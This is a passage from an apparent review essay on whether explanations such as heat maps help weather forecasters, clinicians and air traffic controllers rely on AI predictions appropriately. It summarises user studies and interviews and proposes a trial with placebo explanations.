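Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments compare real explanations with placebos as well as with no explanation. For an insulin-dosing model, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes shuffling the contributions among the patient's features without changing the recommended dose or telling the doctors. A weather researcher could easily make a similar placebo by showing forecasters the model's real probability with a heat map from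 another storm.

### Plausible explanations that are false

False explanations do not always persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received "bogus" (plausible but not faithful) explanations of an AI's predictions. People tended to follow their own intuition, and those given bogus explanations followed the AI less often than those given none.

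*Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) found the opposite in a study of 162 people using an unreliable system whose answers were hard to check. People who saw potentially misleading explanations reported more trust than people who saw only the predictions.

The results may differ because people could judge the answer for themselves better in one experiment than in the other. Most people have an opinion about a pop song, and a poor argument for the other view might strengthen that opinion. On an unfamiliar task, the explanation may be the only sign they have of whether the answer is good. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this. If it is right, forecasters would probably resist a bad explanation of an ordinary storm but could be vulnerable with a marginal one, where their own judgement is least certain. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) also showed that people's trust in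 a model can rise when someone deliberately chooses misleading explanations of it.

### Doctors, chest X-rays and biased models

The large experiment closest to giving a forecaster a saliency map took place in medicine. Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states and asked each to review nine cases of acute respiratory failure. For every case, the clinicians saw the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, then judged how likely the patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

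The clinicians reviewed two cases without AI, to measure their unaided accuracy, and six with an AI's estimates for the three diseases. A ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. In three of the AI cases, the estimates came from a standard model. In the other three, one estimate came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive the estimates with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used, and 231 to receive only the estimates.

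The trial's registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* (University of Michigan), lists three biased models. One always gave a high probability of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, one of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and one of COPD when the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biased models.

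The heat maps made these faults visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two maps for a patient with pneumonia. The standard model's map highlights the lung. The biased model's map highlights bones because the researchers had trained that model to predict age, though they presented its output as a pneumonia estimate. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought such maps made the problem obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

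Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table adds the reported changes to that figure.

| | Estimates only | Estimates and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model improved it, and the heat maps did not clearly reduce the loss. With a biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The researchers had predicted in the trial's registration that heat maps would help clinicians recover part of the lost accuracy. The experiment neither confirms nor rules out a partial recovery, since the interval's upper limit is more than half of the loss, but it makes a full recovery very unlikely.

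The heat maps did not clearly make clinicians more gullible either. If the maps had only persuaded, accuracy should have fallen further when the model was biased, but it rose slightly. Clinicians seem to have been persuaded by the estimate itself, and the heat map failed as a safeguard. One reason may be that, as Jabbour put it, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Someone who reads a bright patch on the ribs as a finding, rather than as a sign that the model is relying on the wrong part of the image, will learn nothing about the model's reliability.

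According to The Hospitalist, the biased models mainly reduced specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. This follows from the design, in which every bias raised the estimated probability. The experiment therefore tested the equivalent of false alarms in forecasting, and it provides no evidence on whether a heat map would help a forecaster notice that a model had wrongly dismissed a dangerous storm.

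### From an X-ray to a radar image

Forecasters, like the clinicians in this experiment, combine an AI's probability with other evidence and make a decision they have to justify. Both may see a coloured overlay on an image they know how to read. But their situations differ in ways that could make forecasters better or worse at catching a faulty model.

Forecasters may be better placed than these clinicians to notice a model's faults. The clinicians treat patients with respiratory failure but are not radiologists, who might have understood the heat maps better, whereas forecasters read radar throughout their careers. Forecasters also use the same model for months, so they have time to become suspicious if the bright patches keep appearing in the same irrelevant place. Each clinician had only three cases in which to discover a bias, mixed with others in which the AI was sound. A new radar scan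 may also soon contradict a bad forecast, while the X-ray in an online case never changes.

However, a faulty weather model is unlikely to produce such an obviously wrong map. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a model that relies only on bones must be using something other than signs of the disease. The atmosphere has no such clear boundary between relevant and irrelevant areas. A bright patch 100 kilometres upwind of a storm could be an error, or it could mark the moist air that will feed the storm an hour later. Trained clinicians overlooked a map that broke a simple anatomical rule, so forecasters are unlikely to catch every fault in maps that have no such rule.

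The clinicians were also answering an online survey that did not affect patients' treatment, so they did not face the time pressure or high stakes that forecasters face on a warning shift.

### Heat maps with other medical professionals

A smaller study tested the heat map separately from the AI's diagnosis. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged each image first without AI help, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The researchers intentionally used a poor model, which was right on 12 of the 21 examinations.

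| Accuracy | Image alone | After the heat map | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heat map didn't help people when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell after the heat map and a little more after the diagnosis, though these falls were not statistically clear. The harm was clearest in examinations with a real abnormality, where accuracy, averaged over the two groups, fell from 66% to 58% after the heat map, then rose to 72% after the diagnosis. The drop may have happened because a bright patch in the wrong place drew attention away from the fracture.

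Students reported changing their minds after seeing a heat map in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. Everyone's trust fell during the study, from about 4 out of 5 to just over 3, so people seem to have noticed that the AI was poor. Its wrong diagnoses still made them less accurate than they had been alone. The conditions were far from clinical, since each person received only three examinations and many viewed them on a phone. No group looked again without a heat map, so a second look could explain some of the changes.

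An AI's answer can be very persuasive without any explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82% to 46%. People could come to trust a weather model in the same way if it does well in its first few storms.

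*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, most of them heat maps or other attributions. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two that found protection used designs meant to counter over-reliance, by adding friction or presenting contrasting arguments. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with the AI on 86% of the examples where its prediction had deliberately been made wrong. That figure alone doesn't show how often they would have done so without an explanation.

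Most of these studies are small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight at low risk of bias. One of the eight tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, so nearly all the benefit came from the prediction. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and reduced diagnostic accuracy, while trust stayed about the same.

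### Good and bad explanations of a forecast

Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *XForecast*, studied written explanations of forecasts for yearly data, such as tourism figures. A language model wrote a few sentences on each forecast, for example that a recent decline would continue with some ups and downs. To test each explanation, the researchers asked GPT-4, a language model standing in for a person, to predict the forecasting model's output with and without it. An explanation counted as useful if it brought GPT-4's prediction closer to that output.

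They then chose 20 series on which two versions of this test agreed. Participants drew their own forecast for each series, read the explanation and drew the forecast again. Explanations the test had classed as useful improved the forecasts by 5% on average, and the others made them worse by 11%.

People evidently used the content of the explanations, since a placebo effect alone would not push the two groups in opposite directions. If both figures held generally, explanations would have to be useful more than 69% of the time (11/16) to help on average, but 20 series are too few to rely on that number. People's results also agreed only moderately with the automated classification (kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

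The method also scores people's forecasts by how close they are to the model's forecast, not to what later happened. A 5% improvement therefore means that people became better at anticipating the model. If the model was wrong, an explanation that improved this score would have led people towards its mistake. A weather service testing explanations this way would also need to score forecasters against the observed weather.

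### When persuasion might help

An explanation that merely persuades can still improve decisions if people are ignoring a sound model. Ud Din and colleagues describe a possible example. In a hospital emergency department, 45 physicians received an accurate AI's predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps during real work but did not change their diagnoses. If the AI was right in some cases where the physicians were wrong, a more persuasive display would have helped those patients.

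Whether persuasion helps depends on the advice that people would otherwise reject, because it can change only those decisions. Let s be the share of the rejected advice that is right, R the cost of wrongly rejecting advice and A the cost of wrongly accepting it. If persuasion works equally well on right and wrong advice, it does good when

s · R > (1 − s) · A.

In the invented example of 100 warnings, the model was right 80% of the time, and the operator without explanations rejected 20 right warnings and 12 wrong ones. The share of rejected warnings that were right, s, is therefore 20/32, or 62.5%. Persuasion would help this operator as long as a wrong acceptance does less than 1.67 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. That condition may well hold for tornado warnings, where a miss is often the worse mistake. An operator who rejected only the 12 wrong warnings would have an s of zero,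 and any persuasion would do harm. A model's high average accuracy is therefore not enough to justify a persuasive display, because persuasion can do less good when users are already better at spotting the model's mistakes.

The value of s can also change without anyone noticing. A model may do well in spring and badly in autumn, or get worse after a change in the radar data, and a placebo explanation would be just as convincing throughout. Jabbour and colleagues' results show how much harm this can do, since a biased model lowered accuracy by about two to four times as much as a sound one raised it. Eiband and colleagues liken deceptive placebos to "dark patterns", interface designs that trick people, but suggest that a placebo could stand in temporarily until a system has enough data for a real explanation.

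A more honest remedy for under-reliance is to show people how well the model performs. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that developers should stop using post-hoc explanations to build users' trust and instead have qualified experts test AI predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. For a storm model, that could mean displaying how often its 60% forecasts came true in similar storms. This record would encourage forecasters to rely on a good model and, unlike a placebo explanation, would encourage them less if the model got worse. The paper does not test this approach on users, and the rarest storms may have too few past cases for a reliable record.

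## Trials with professional operators

Each spring, forecasters and researchers test new storm guidance on live weather at the Hazardous Weather Testbed, run by the US weather agency NOAA. In 2022, some of them received an AI system with a graphic meant to explain it. Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, found that people who had the system made better forecasts than people who didn't, but this finding doesn't establish whether the graphic contributed.

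### The 2022 severe-storm trial

The AI took its input from the Warn-on-Forecast System (WoFS), which runs 18 parallel physics-based simulations of the storms in one part of the country. Software merged each storm's simulated positions over 30 minutes into a track, and summarised the storm's strength and surroundings across the runs. From these summaries, the AI estimated the chance that the storm would produce a tornado, severe hail or severe wind, with the same thresholds as ProbSevere. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted predictors, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. (The U-Net that Flora, Varga and colleagues described in 2026 is a later system.)

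The trial ran on weekdays from 2 May to 3 June. Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other people, such as researchers and model developers. Both groups could use all the ordinary WoFS maps, and the experimental group also had the AI's probabilities and the graphic. The organisers assigned people at random and moved them between groups during the week. The groups worked online in separate video calls.

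Participants drew maps of the probability of each hazard, called outlooks, for 4 to 5 p.m. and 5 to 6 p.m. US Central time. They drew first versions in the early afternoon and updated them when newer simulations arrived. Flora and colleagues later compared the outlooks with storm reports, counting a place as hit if the hazard occurred within 39 kilometres of it.

One measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a place that was hit had a higher forecast probability than a place that wasn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Weather Service forecasters with the AI scored 0.91 for hail, 0.90 for wind and 0.83 for tornadoes, higher in each case than those without it. These scores somewhat overstate everyone's skill, because most of the map has no severe weather and many of those places are easy to identify.

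A stricter measure comes from the performance diagram, which plots the share of severe weather that the forecasts caught against the share of alarms that were right. Correct forecasts for places without severe weather don't count. On this measure, the forecasters with the AI did 20–25% better for hail and wind. For tornadoes the gain was over 50%, but there were only 70 tornado reports in the forecast hours, compared with 815 for wind. Participants also rated the previous day's outlooks from 1 to 5, and gave significantly higher ratings for all three hazards to the Weather Service forecasters who had used the AI.

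The AI helped the other participants too. Their averaged outlooks did about as well as, or better than, those of the Weather Service forecasters who had no AI.

The AI sometimes led forecasters to widen an outlook and sometimes to narrow it. On 3 May, the ordinary maps showed only weak winds in north-west Ohio, but the AI highlighted the area. Forecasters with the AI drew a wind outlook almost ten times as large as the control forecasters' and caught severe winds that the control forecasters missed. On 26 May, the control forecasters' outlook was six times as large as the one drawn with the AI, and one forecaster with the AI had picked out a small area that matched the reports well.

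The trial also offers a little evidence on over-reliance. Flora and colleagues found that when the outlooks made with the AI were poor, those made without it were poor as well, so the AI doesn't seem to have led forecasters into many mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. But both groups relied on the same simulations, which could have misled them both, and nobody counted how often forecasters followed the AI when it was wrong.

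Both groups were moderately confident in their outlooks, with no significant difference between them, even though one group's forecasts were better. A trial that measured only confidence could have missed the improvement.

Flora and colleagues had also expected the AI to save work by condensing many maps into one. Instead, participants with the AI reported viewing more WoFS products, often eleven or more, while control participants often viewed ten or fewer. The researchers think people checked other maps when the AI highlighted an unexpected area. If so, this is a good sign, since explanations in the fact-checking experiment made people check less. The extra maps also complicate the result because they may have improved the outlooks, although an earlier WoFS study found no significant link between the number of products people viewed and the quality of their forecasts.

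### A graphic with five predictors

Participants clicked on a storm's track to open the graphic, which listed five predictors for the chosen hazard and showed where the storm's value for each fell among past storms that had produced that hazard. Flora and colleagues chose the five predictors by combining several rankings of importance with their own judgement. The predictors were the same for every storm.

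Like ProbSevere's list of predictors, the graphic is not an attribution. It used the same five predictors for the logistic regression and the random forest, so if the two models gave a storm quite different probabilities, it would not show why.

A typical value is not always strong evidence, either. Suppose a storm's rotation falls within the range that covers the middle half of past severe storms. If 40% of harmless storms also fall within that range, the odds that this storm is severe rise by a factor of only 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The comparison would be more useful if it also showed the harmless storms. Even without them, it could warn a forecaster that a storm is unusual, much like the short notice that helped people in the apartment experiments.

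Most participants rated the graphic at least somewhat useful for every hazard, though slightly less useful than the AI's probabilities. Of the 122 responses about how the graphic had affected confidence, 104 came from people who said they had used it, and many of those were neutral. Some people felt more confident because they understood the AI's inputs better. Others had barely looked at the graphic or didn't know how to use it to change an outlook, and some found it added to information overload.

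Participants also compared a picture of this graphic with one whose predictors varied from storm to storm. The most common answer was a preference for the storm-specific version. One participant said the choice should depend on the storm's location, with fixed predictors in places that often have severe winds and storm-specific ones elsewhere. These preferences were based only on pictures, since nobody used the storm-specific version to make forecasts during the trial.

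### Why the trial can't isolate the explanation

The experimental group received the probabilities and the graphic together, so the trial can't show whether the graphic improved the outlooks, did nothing or made them slightly worse. Separating the effects would have required a third group that received only the probabilities.

The models were also simpler than those that most need explaining. A forecaster can understand a random forest's list of predictors fairly quickly, but a heat map of a deep network's radar input takes more interpretation. The trial provides no evidence about how forecasters would use such a map.

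Both groups used the same website. The organisers often reminded the control participants not to open the AI pages, but relied on their honour to comply. Any cheating would probably have made the groups more alike, so it is more likely to have hidden part of the AI's benefit than to have created it.

The participants were a more serious limitation. People who apply to the testbed tend to be eager to try new tools, and Flora and colleagues acknowledge that some may have trusted the AI too much. Forecasters on a normal shift have other duties and less time for a new display. Most participants had only a few days with the system, which may explain some of the disuse. Over a whole season, people could come to value the graphic or learn to ignore it.

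### Later trials with hazard forecasters

The testbed ran a similar comparison in 2024, which Clark, Jirak and colleagues (2024) describe in *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2024*. Two groups forecast severe weather up to two hours ahead, one with probabilities from a newer machine-learning system, WoFS-PHI, and one without. Two to five Weather Service forecasters a week received extra training and continued into the evening. In the preliminary results, participants again rated the outlooks made with the AI higher. The trial tested the effect of providing the AI guidance and did not test the effect of explaining it.

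No published trial seems to have given professional forecasters of storms, floods, avalanches or wildfires the same AI forecast with and without an explanation and then measured their decisions. The closest study of a deep network comes from South Korea. In *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed four forecasters three versions of a display for a U-Net that predicts rain from radar up to six hours ahead. The first showed only the forecast. The second added the network's past performance in similar rain, an attribution map, and its confidence at each point. The third simplified the attributions and added other weather maps.

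The four forecasters reported more trust in both versions with explanations. But they found the attribution map hard to understand, and thought they were unlikely to use it or the confidence display in practice because they often have to decide quickly and the displays took too much effort. Ratings from four people are very limited evidence, and the study did not test whether the added trust was warranted.

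The attribution method seemed a reasonable choice. Kim and colleagues chose integrated gradients because removing the areas it highlighted damaged the forecast faster than removing those highlighted by other methods. Experts could match some of the individual maps to known weather. In one case the high scores lay along the edge of the radar's range, probably because the rain was arriving from beyond it, and the researchers treated this as an artefact.

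Attributions averaged over 75 cases showed that the network mostly responded to rain within about 150 kilometres of the place it was forecasting for. Rain moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two and a half hours, so the researchers suggest that its forecasts for three or more hours ahead may be guesses. Remembering that limit would be easier for a forecaster than reading a heat map for every storm.

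Avalanche researchers have explained the predictions of a model used alongside professional forecasters, but they have not tested how the explanations affect those forecasters. *Integrating Automated Avalanche Detections for Validating and Explaining Avalanche Forecasting Models* (Pérez-Guillén, Simeon and colleagues, 2024) applies SHAP to a random forest that predicts the danger level in the Swiss Alps. On 28 January 2021, the model gave a 77% probability to level 4, the second highest on the public scale, at about the time a very large avalanche reached the valley floor. SHAP attributed the prediction mainly to heavy snowfall, including 34 centimetres in a day. The researchers say that SHAP plots let forecasters see which factors drive a prediction. This prediction was correct, so the example cannot show whether a forecaster would recognise a wrong one.

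### Trials with air traffic controllers

Air traffic control provides better evidence because researchers there have varied the explanation separately. Like forecasters, controllers watch moving objects on a map and must act before a danger develops. For *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. In each test, two aircraft were on course to come too close, and an AI advised turning one of them.

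The simplest display showed the advised heading as a line. The second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft into conflict. The third also explained the solution in words, including how far apart the aircraft should pass. The researchers also varied the advice, which matched either the controller's own habits, the group's habits, or a computer-optimised solution. They had recorded those habits weeks earlier, when each controller solved 36 conflicts without advice. Every controller then worked through all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

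The level of explanation had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded to the advice. The researchers had expected fuller explanations to make responses more favourable, but the trend was towards less acceptance and agreement.

Westin and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped controllers notice when they disagreed with the AI. In one Italian scenario, they grouped the controllers by how close their usual spacing was to the optimised advice. With the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual spacing was close to the advice typically left the advised spacing unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.6 nautical miles. The groups differed in the same direction with the simpler displays, but not significantly.

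This evidence calls for some caution because each group had only seven to nine controllers. The seven measures, three displays and four scenarios also allow 84 tests. About four of these would be significant by chance, and the researchers report eleven significant results.

If the account is right, the explanation did more than persuade, because controllers used its content to separate advice they liked from advice they didn't. But they judged the advice against their own habits, not by whether it was correct, and the trial included no comparison between right and wrong advice. The optimised advice was designed to keep the aircraft 6.6 to 10.7 nautical miles apart, above the required minimum of 5, so controllers who changed it were not necessarily correcting a mistake.

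*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary observations of controllers finding faults. Controllers thought aloud while they watched two automated systems direct simulated traffic. The display circled the aircraft that a system identified as relevant to its next decision, and one system also showed its planned routes.

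The controllers noticed that the simpler system was treating an aircraft as a risk because another, only 12 knots faster, was catching up with it, and they concluded that the system was too cautious. Their trust depended on how they saw the systems behave, and one controller described becoming more negative each time a system failed to act early. They found the planned routes useful but complicated.

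The trial had no control group, so the controllers might have found the same faults by watching the traffic alone. The display did have an advantage over a typical heat map, because it used a concept from their own work. Controllers already judge which aircraft are relevant, so they can immediately compare their choices with the system's selection. Similarly, a forecaster might find a list of the storms and fronts behind a forecast easier to check than a patch of coloured pixels.

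### A trial that would answer the question

A decisive trial would give working forecasters the same AI forecasts with different displays and compare how often they followed the correct forecasts and the wrong ones. It would need at least three displays. The first would show only the AI's probability, and the second would add an attribution map for the storm. The third would replace that map with a placebo, a map from another storm moved and rotated so that its bright patches fell in believable places. A fourth could show the model's track record in similar storms instead of a map.

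Before the trial, the researchers would have to check the real maps for faithfulness by changing the highlighted inputs and rerunning the model. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a failure came from the attribution method or from the forecasters.

Replayed storms would suit the main trial better than live weather. Flora and colleagues used live weather partly so that nobody would recognise a past event, but a live season may contain few serious AI errors. Researchers could instead replay little-known storms at normal speed, with dates and place names removed. Forecasters would remember a storm they had already seen, so different forecasters would see each storm with different displays. The software would control which display each forecaster saw, so researchers would not have to trust forecasters to use only the one assigned to them.

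The wrong forecasts should include both false alarms and misses, because the chest X-ray trial tested only the equivalent of false alarms. Some should come from a model with a planted fault, such as a reliance on radar errors, that a faithful attribution map would reveal. The researchers would also have to decide in advance which forecast probability counts as advice to issue a warning, and how heavily to weigh each kind of mistake.

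The table gives some invented results as changes in acceptance, in percentage points, compared with the probability alone.

| Real map: right forecasts | Real map: wrong forecasts | Placebo: right forecasts | Placebo: wrong forecasts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −10 | 0 | 0 | The map's content helps forecasters tell right from wrong |
| +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | Any map persuades, and the content adds nothing |
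| +10 | 0 | +10 | +10 | A map persuades, but the real content protects against errors |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Forecasters ignore the maps |

The researchers would also need forecasters' own initial judgements. Asking for these could make forecasters rely less on the AI, as it seemed to in the meal experiment. To check for this, the researchers could ask for them on a random half of the storms and compare the results with those from the other half.

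The trial would have to be larger than most of those with professionals so far. Take the first operator in the invented example of 100 warnings, who accepted 75% of right warnings and 40% of wrong ones, and suppose again that the AI is right 80% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap between those rates, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of decisions on wrong forecasts for each display must be about

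m = (2.8/0.10)² × 2 × (0.75 × 0.25/4 + 0.40 × 0.60) ≈ 450.

The 2.8 is the standard multiplier for those two percentages, and the formula divides by 4 because right forecasts are four times as common as wrong ones. Adding 1,800 decisions on right forecasts brings the total to 2,250 per display, or 50 storms for each of 45 forecasters. With three displays, each forecaster would judge 150 storms. At ten minutes each, that would take 25 hours, which would fit into a week at the testbed. The formula treats every decision as independent, but some storms are harder than others, so the number needed could well be higher.

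Part of the trial should show operators several storms at once, because they may find a map helpful with one storm but not read it when there are six. If the maps still helped, a weather service could run a second stage during a normal season, using software that randomly showed or hid the map for each storm and recorded the warnings.

The Swiss avalanche service would be another good place for a trial. During winter 2020–21, its danger model ran in real time without influencing the public bulletin, and the two agreed about 70% of the time. An explanation could make the most difference when they disagree. Outcomes would be harder to judge than for tornadoes, because a slope can be dangerous all day without an avalanche. Seismic detectors record avalanches even in bad visibility, but those at the site Pérez-Guillén and colleagues studied recorded only 24 natural dry-snow avalanches in the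 whole winter.

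## Interviews and surveys of forecasters

Until weather services run such trials, much of the evidence about forecasters and explanations will come from interviews and surveys. Interviews can show what forecasters look for in a new model and why, which an experiment that only counts decisions would miss. But they can't establish whether those forecasters would rely on the model at the right times.

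### Sixteen forecasters and two new models

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters online for about 90 minutes each between October 2021 and May 2022. Nine forecasters reviewed a convolutional network that estimates whether a storm will be a supercell (a long-lived, rotating storm), part of a line of storms, or disorganised. The other seven reviewed a random forest that estimates the chance of hail at least an inch across. Both models forecast up to 36 hours ahead and were new to the forecasters.

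Each forecaster read a slide of basic facts about the model and rated its trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then opened six virtual notes about the model, thinking aloud as they decided whether each note raised the model's trustworthiness, lowered it or made no difference, and then rated the model again. The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, though three forecasters who saw the hail model declined to give a first rating because they knew too little about it. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

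| Subject of the note | Raised trustworthiness | No effect | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (how past forecasts compared with what happened) | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training data | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive maps (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Use with a second physics-based model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
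| Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 94 judgements in the table, 71 were favourable and three were unfavourable. The models may have deserved these ratings, since their verification statistics impressed several forecasters. But information can make a model seem more trustworthy without helping forecasters notice its errors. Nobody reviewed a version with poor statistics or unsuitable training data, so the ratings might have risen almost as much for a worse model.

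One note contained a real warning that the developers had trained the storm-type network on simulations from one physics-based model and then applied it to another, which can make a network fail. Two of the nine forecasters became more cautious. Four trusted the network more, because its storms appeared in sensible places or because it seemed to handle the change well. They may have been right, but a flawed network can also put storms in sensible places.

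Forecasters also judged the models by whether the output matched their own understanding of storms. One gave the storm-type network an initial 8 because "it meshes well with my conceptual model". This test of plausibility will catch an absurd forecast, but a forecaster who trusts a model for agreeing with them will trust it least when it correctly disagrees, which is when it could help most. Cains and colleagues suggest studying what forecasters do when an explanation contradicts their understanding of the atmosphere.

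### How forecasters rated heat maps and variable rankings

Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 features of guidance as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. They rated each feature twice, once for training and once for live forecasting. One feature was knowing which information the model treated as most important, for example from rankings of input variables or attribution heat maps.

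At least half of the forecasters called 13 of the features essential for one purpose or both:

| When essential | Features |
|---|---|
| Training and live use | Comparing the guidance with observations; its failure modes; its verification; its verification against other guidance; interacting with it; seeing the inputs behind an output; knowing the input variables |
| Training only | Why it works or fails; how it derives its output; its training data; its predictions for past cases |
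| Live use only | Comparing it with similar guidance; seeing how it changes over time |

Rankings and heat maps are not on this list, so fewer than half of the forecasters called them essential for either purpose. The same is true of knowing how the model weights each input. Some of the other forecasters may still have considered these useful. The survey asked about rankings and heat maps as a single item, so forecasters couldn't say they wanted only one of the two.

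The forecasters wanted explanations, but mostly during training. All 16 thought it essential or useful to know why a new product works or fails when they are learning it. One wanted an explanation of how the storm-type network derives its probabilities as "preseason training", not necessarily for use on the day of severe weather. Another was happy to learn as much as possible, "but obviously not in a warning scenario".

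These forecasters asked for something closer to a global explanation than a local one. They would get an attribution map during the storm, when they have the least time to study it.

The exception was seeing the inputs behind an output, which at least half of the forecasters called essential in live use too. One forecaster noticed a high supercell probability behind a line of storms, where they wouldn't normally expect one, and wanted to check whether a track of strong rotation in the simulation had caused it. A faithful attribution could shorten that search by identifying the input field responsible.

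Another forecaster wanted to know how the model combined its inputs because that would leave less to check. If they knew that a product already included wind shear and the energy available to storms, they wouldn't need to look at all the other parameters. This would save time on a busy shift but remove a chance to catch the model's mistakes. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw an explanation likewise opened fewer source documents.

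### Trust built over many storms

Forecasters who rated the model highly were not necessarily ready to use it. One whose final rating was 8 still needed "my own personal experience" to trust it further, and another wanted to see more events, including one with real radar. Cains and colleagues conclude that trust in new guidance develops in three overlapping stages. Forecasters first decide whether it makes sense, then study its verification and past cases outside their shifts, and finally watch it in live weather alongside tools they know.

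Over the years, forecasters learn which model does best in which situation and how to correct for each one's weaknesses. They disagreed about how much they needed to know about a model's workings. If a model performed well, one forecaster would "latch on to it right away" without knowing what was in it. Another needed to understand a black box and see it in action before trusting it, but added that the details mattered less after that.

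Experience is a better basis for warranted trust than a slide deck, because a forecaster can learn from it when a model is right and when it is wrong. But one person's experience is a small sample. If a model fails on a kind of storm that makes up 5% of all storms, a forecaster who has watched 20 storms has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never having seen one. Early luck can also mislead, since a model that is right 80% of the time will get its first five storms right about a third of the time. Verification statistics can cover far more storms than one forecaster sees, but they may hide a local weakness that someone who works in the area would notice.

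Forecasters may also mean something different by "explainable" than developers do. For *Forecaster Perceptions of Trustworthiness, Explainability, and Interpretability*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) asked more than 25 forecasters what these terms meant to them. In the preliminary results, forecasters talked about their experience with a product, its display, and whether it would help them communicate with colleagues and partners such as emergency managers, while AI researchers' publications focused on performance and technical understanding. Forecasters who ask for an explainable model may therefore want a reason they can give an emergency manager, while developers may give them a saliency map.

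### Hopes, fears and the "AI" label

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines all 16 interviews from the first study with 13 more about a model for coastal fog, so the total of 29 is not independent confirmation of that study. The interviews ended in July 2023, when many forecasters still had little experience with AI models at work.

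No participant opposed using AI in forecasting, but the researchers caution that opponents may have declined to take part or been reluctant to speak openly to people who work on AI. They chose forecast offices at random, but replaced any office that had no time or no interested forecaster.

Several forecasters worried about over-reliance. One, who had used machine learning in a master's degree, thought it was "really easy for those tools to become trusted" and then for people to use them outside the conditions they were trained for. This forecaster would prefer a physics-based model for extreme weather, because a network might have been trained on only one such event in a given county. In this forecaster's account, reliance that was justified at first can turn into over-reliance. An attribution map might not show that a storm is unlike the training data, but a direct notice like the one in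 the apartment experiments could.

Another forecaster said that verification was useful but not enough, and that forecasters need "a bit of a peek under the hood". The forecaster recalled that colleagues came to trust the National Blend of Models, which combines several models' forecasts, once they could see what went into it. This is one person's recollection, and it does not show whether the colleagues also became better at spotting the blend's bad forecasts.

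The label "AI" could also influence people. Wirz and colleagues told 12 of the forecasters only at the end that the product they had reviewed was AI, and none thought less of it. One said they would probably assume a product was better if it used machine learning, but admitted this was probably the wrong way to think about it. For that forecaster, the label might work like a placebo explanation.

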